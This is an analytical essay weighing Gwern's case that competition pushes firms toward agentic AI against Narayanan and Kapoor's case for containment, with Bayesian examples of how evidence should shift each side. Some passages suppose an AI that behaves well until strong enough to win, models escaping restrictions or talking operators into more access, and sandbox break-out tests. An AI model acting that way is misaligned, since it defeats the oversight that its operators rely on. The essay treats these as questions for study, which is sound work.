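Gwern's economic argument is that human approval limits how fast a company can make decisions. Suppose a decision takes two minutes, one for the program and one for the person who approves it. However fast the program becomes, the decision still takes at least a minute, so the company can never do more than double its speed. A rival without the approver has no such limit. Knight's losses do not surprise Gwern, because no high-speed trading firm could stay profitable with many people checking its decisions.

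He also argues that agents learn better than tools. A system that can run experiments and choose its own data will learn things that no fixed dataset contains. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves, but it became better than any human only by playing against itself. An agent also has every option a tool has, since it can choose to only give information.

Some of these examples do not involve a wider action space. AlphaGo only output moves on a Go board. Gwern also cites YouTube's switch from predicting the next video to reinforcement learning that considers a recommendation's later effects. An engineer behind the switch called it YouTube's largest single improvement in two years and said it could "lead the users toward a different state", but the recommender still only selected videos. In these cases, competition rewarded stronger and more far-sighted optimization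 without widening the range of outputs.

This is a problem for supporters of containment, because short-sightedness probably helped to limit the harm from feeds. If competition removes that short-sightedness, the record of the older rankers becomes a poor guide even to future feeds.

Where agents need more kinds of action, the cases from 2026 partly support Gwern. *Aren't AIs just tools?* reports that AI companies are making their systems more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. Coding agents run programs without a person approving each step, and Claude models have run shops with real money. But many coding agents get these powers inside an isolated machine, and the Bank of England's Sarah Breeden said in June 2026 that investors still used AI mainly for lower-risk tasks. Companies have quickly given agents more kinds of action but have been more cautious about which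 systems those actions can affect. The isolation has not always worked as intended, and some agents need access to real accounts and customers to be useful.

### Where narrow systems survive

Narrow systems have survived competition where the job is narrow. A stock exchange accepts only orders, so an order router would not trade faster if it could also write emails. X's ranker still produced a list in 2026, although the company that owns it also builds language models. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of nuclear reactors, where simple automatic systems handle the parts that need superhuman speed and operators control the rest.

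Narayanan and Kapoor also reviewed about 50 kinds of software that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, for example in criminal justice and insurance. Most of it uses statistical methods that are decades old. They think safety is a major reason, because complex models are harder to test. One tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

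Narayanan and Kapoor argue that competition can reward caution. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo had a strong reputation for safety and came to lead the field, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Three companies are too few to establish a general rule. The harm from a manipulative chatbot may also be harder to trace than a car crash, so the company that sells it may never face the same consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out military AI, where Gwern thinks the pressure to remove people from decisions is especially strong.

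A firm can also give an agent general abilities but restrict the actions it can take. A bank could let an agent read the news, write code and invent trading strategies, but send every order through a simple program that rejects anything over a fixed limit. The SEC's rule already requires brokers to check orders this way, whether a person, a formula or a language model produced them. The agent could still try to mislead other traders with its orders, as Sarao did, so the limit would do more to cap the bank's losses than to protect the market.

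### What would change each side's mind

Defenders of the Goodhart argument could learn much more from general agents than they have from feeds. Suppose capable agents with money, email and the ability to run code spend ten years pursuing rough metrics for thousands of companies, and the harm stays mild even where outside checks fail. Someone might think this record had a 30 percent chance of occurring if such agents are catastrophic and a 90 percent chance if they are safe. If they had started with a 30 percent belief that such agents are catastrophic, the record would lower it to 12.5 percent.

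Some defenders would lower their belief less, because they expect a dangerous agent to behave well until it is powerful enough to win. If they raise the 0.3 to 0.8, the belief falls only to 27.6 percent. To persuade them, researchers would need methods that reliably reveal a model's goals, and evidence that those methods work on models trained to hide them.

Supporters of containment should become less confident if a capable model gets past a well-built restriction and does serious harm, or talks its operators into giving it more access. The attack on Hugging Face was a partial case of this. Suppose someone was 70 percent confident that companies could contain capable agents in practice, and thought such an escape had a 20 percent chance of happening by now if she was right and a 60 percent chance if she was wrong. After one escape, her confidence should fall to about 44 percent, a much larger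 change than the whole record of feeds would justify.

She could reasonably choose other numbers, since better security might have prevented the attack. But real companies overlook warnings, as OpenAI did, and containment has to work for them too. The limited damage is also some comfort, though attackers that wanted to do harm might have caused much more.

Narayanan and Kapoor have made some predictions that could count against their view if they fail. They expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Persuading people to give a small bonus to charity would not be enough, in their view, because people often do that willingly. If AI systems regularly talked people into ruinous decisions, confining a system to text would offer little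 protection. Rapid adoption of AI for highly consequential tasks would also count against their view, because they rely on slow adoption to give regulators time. In their 2025 guide, they say that if they are wrong, they are probably "wrong wholesale" rather than slightly.

No safe experiment could settle whether an extremely powerful agent would defeat every restriction. Kovarik and colleagues point out that even indirect evidence usually requires building powerful AI, which adds to the danger if such agents can escape. Developers can still test restrictions in stages by asking a model to break out of an isolated computer that contains nothing of value and recording how often it succeeds. If stronger models succeed more often against the same restrictions, supporters of containment would have to explain why they expect better restrictions to keep pace with stronger models.
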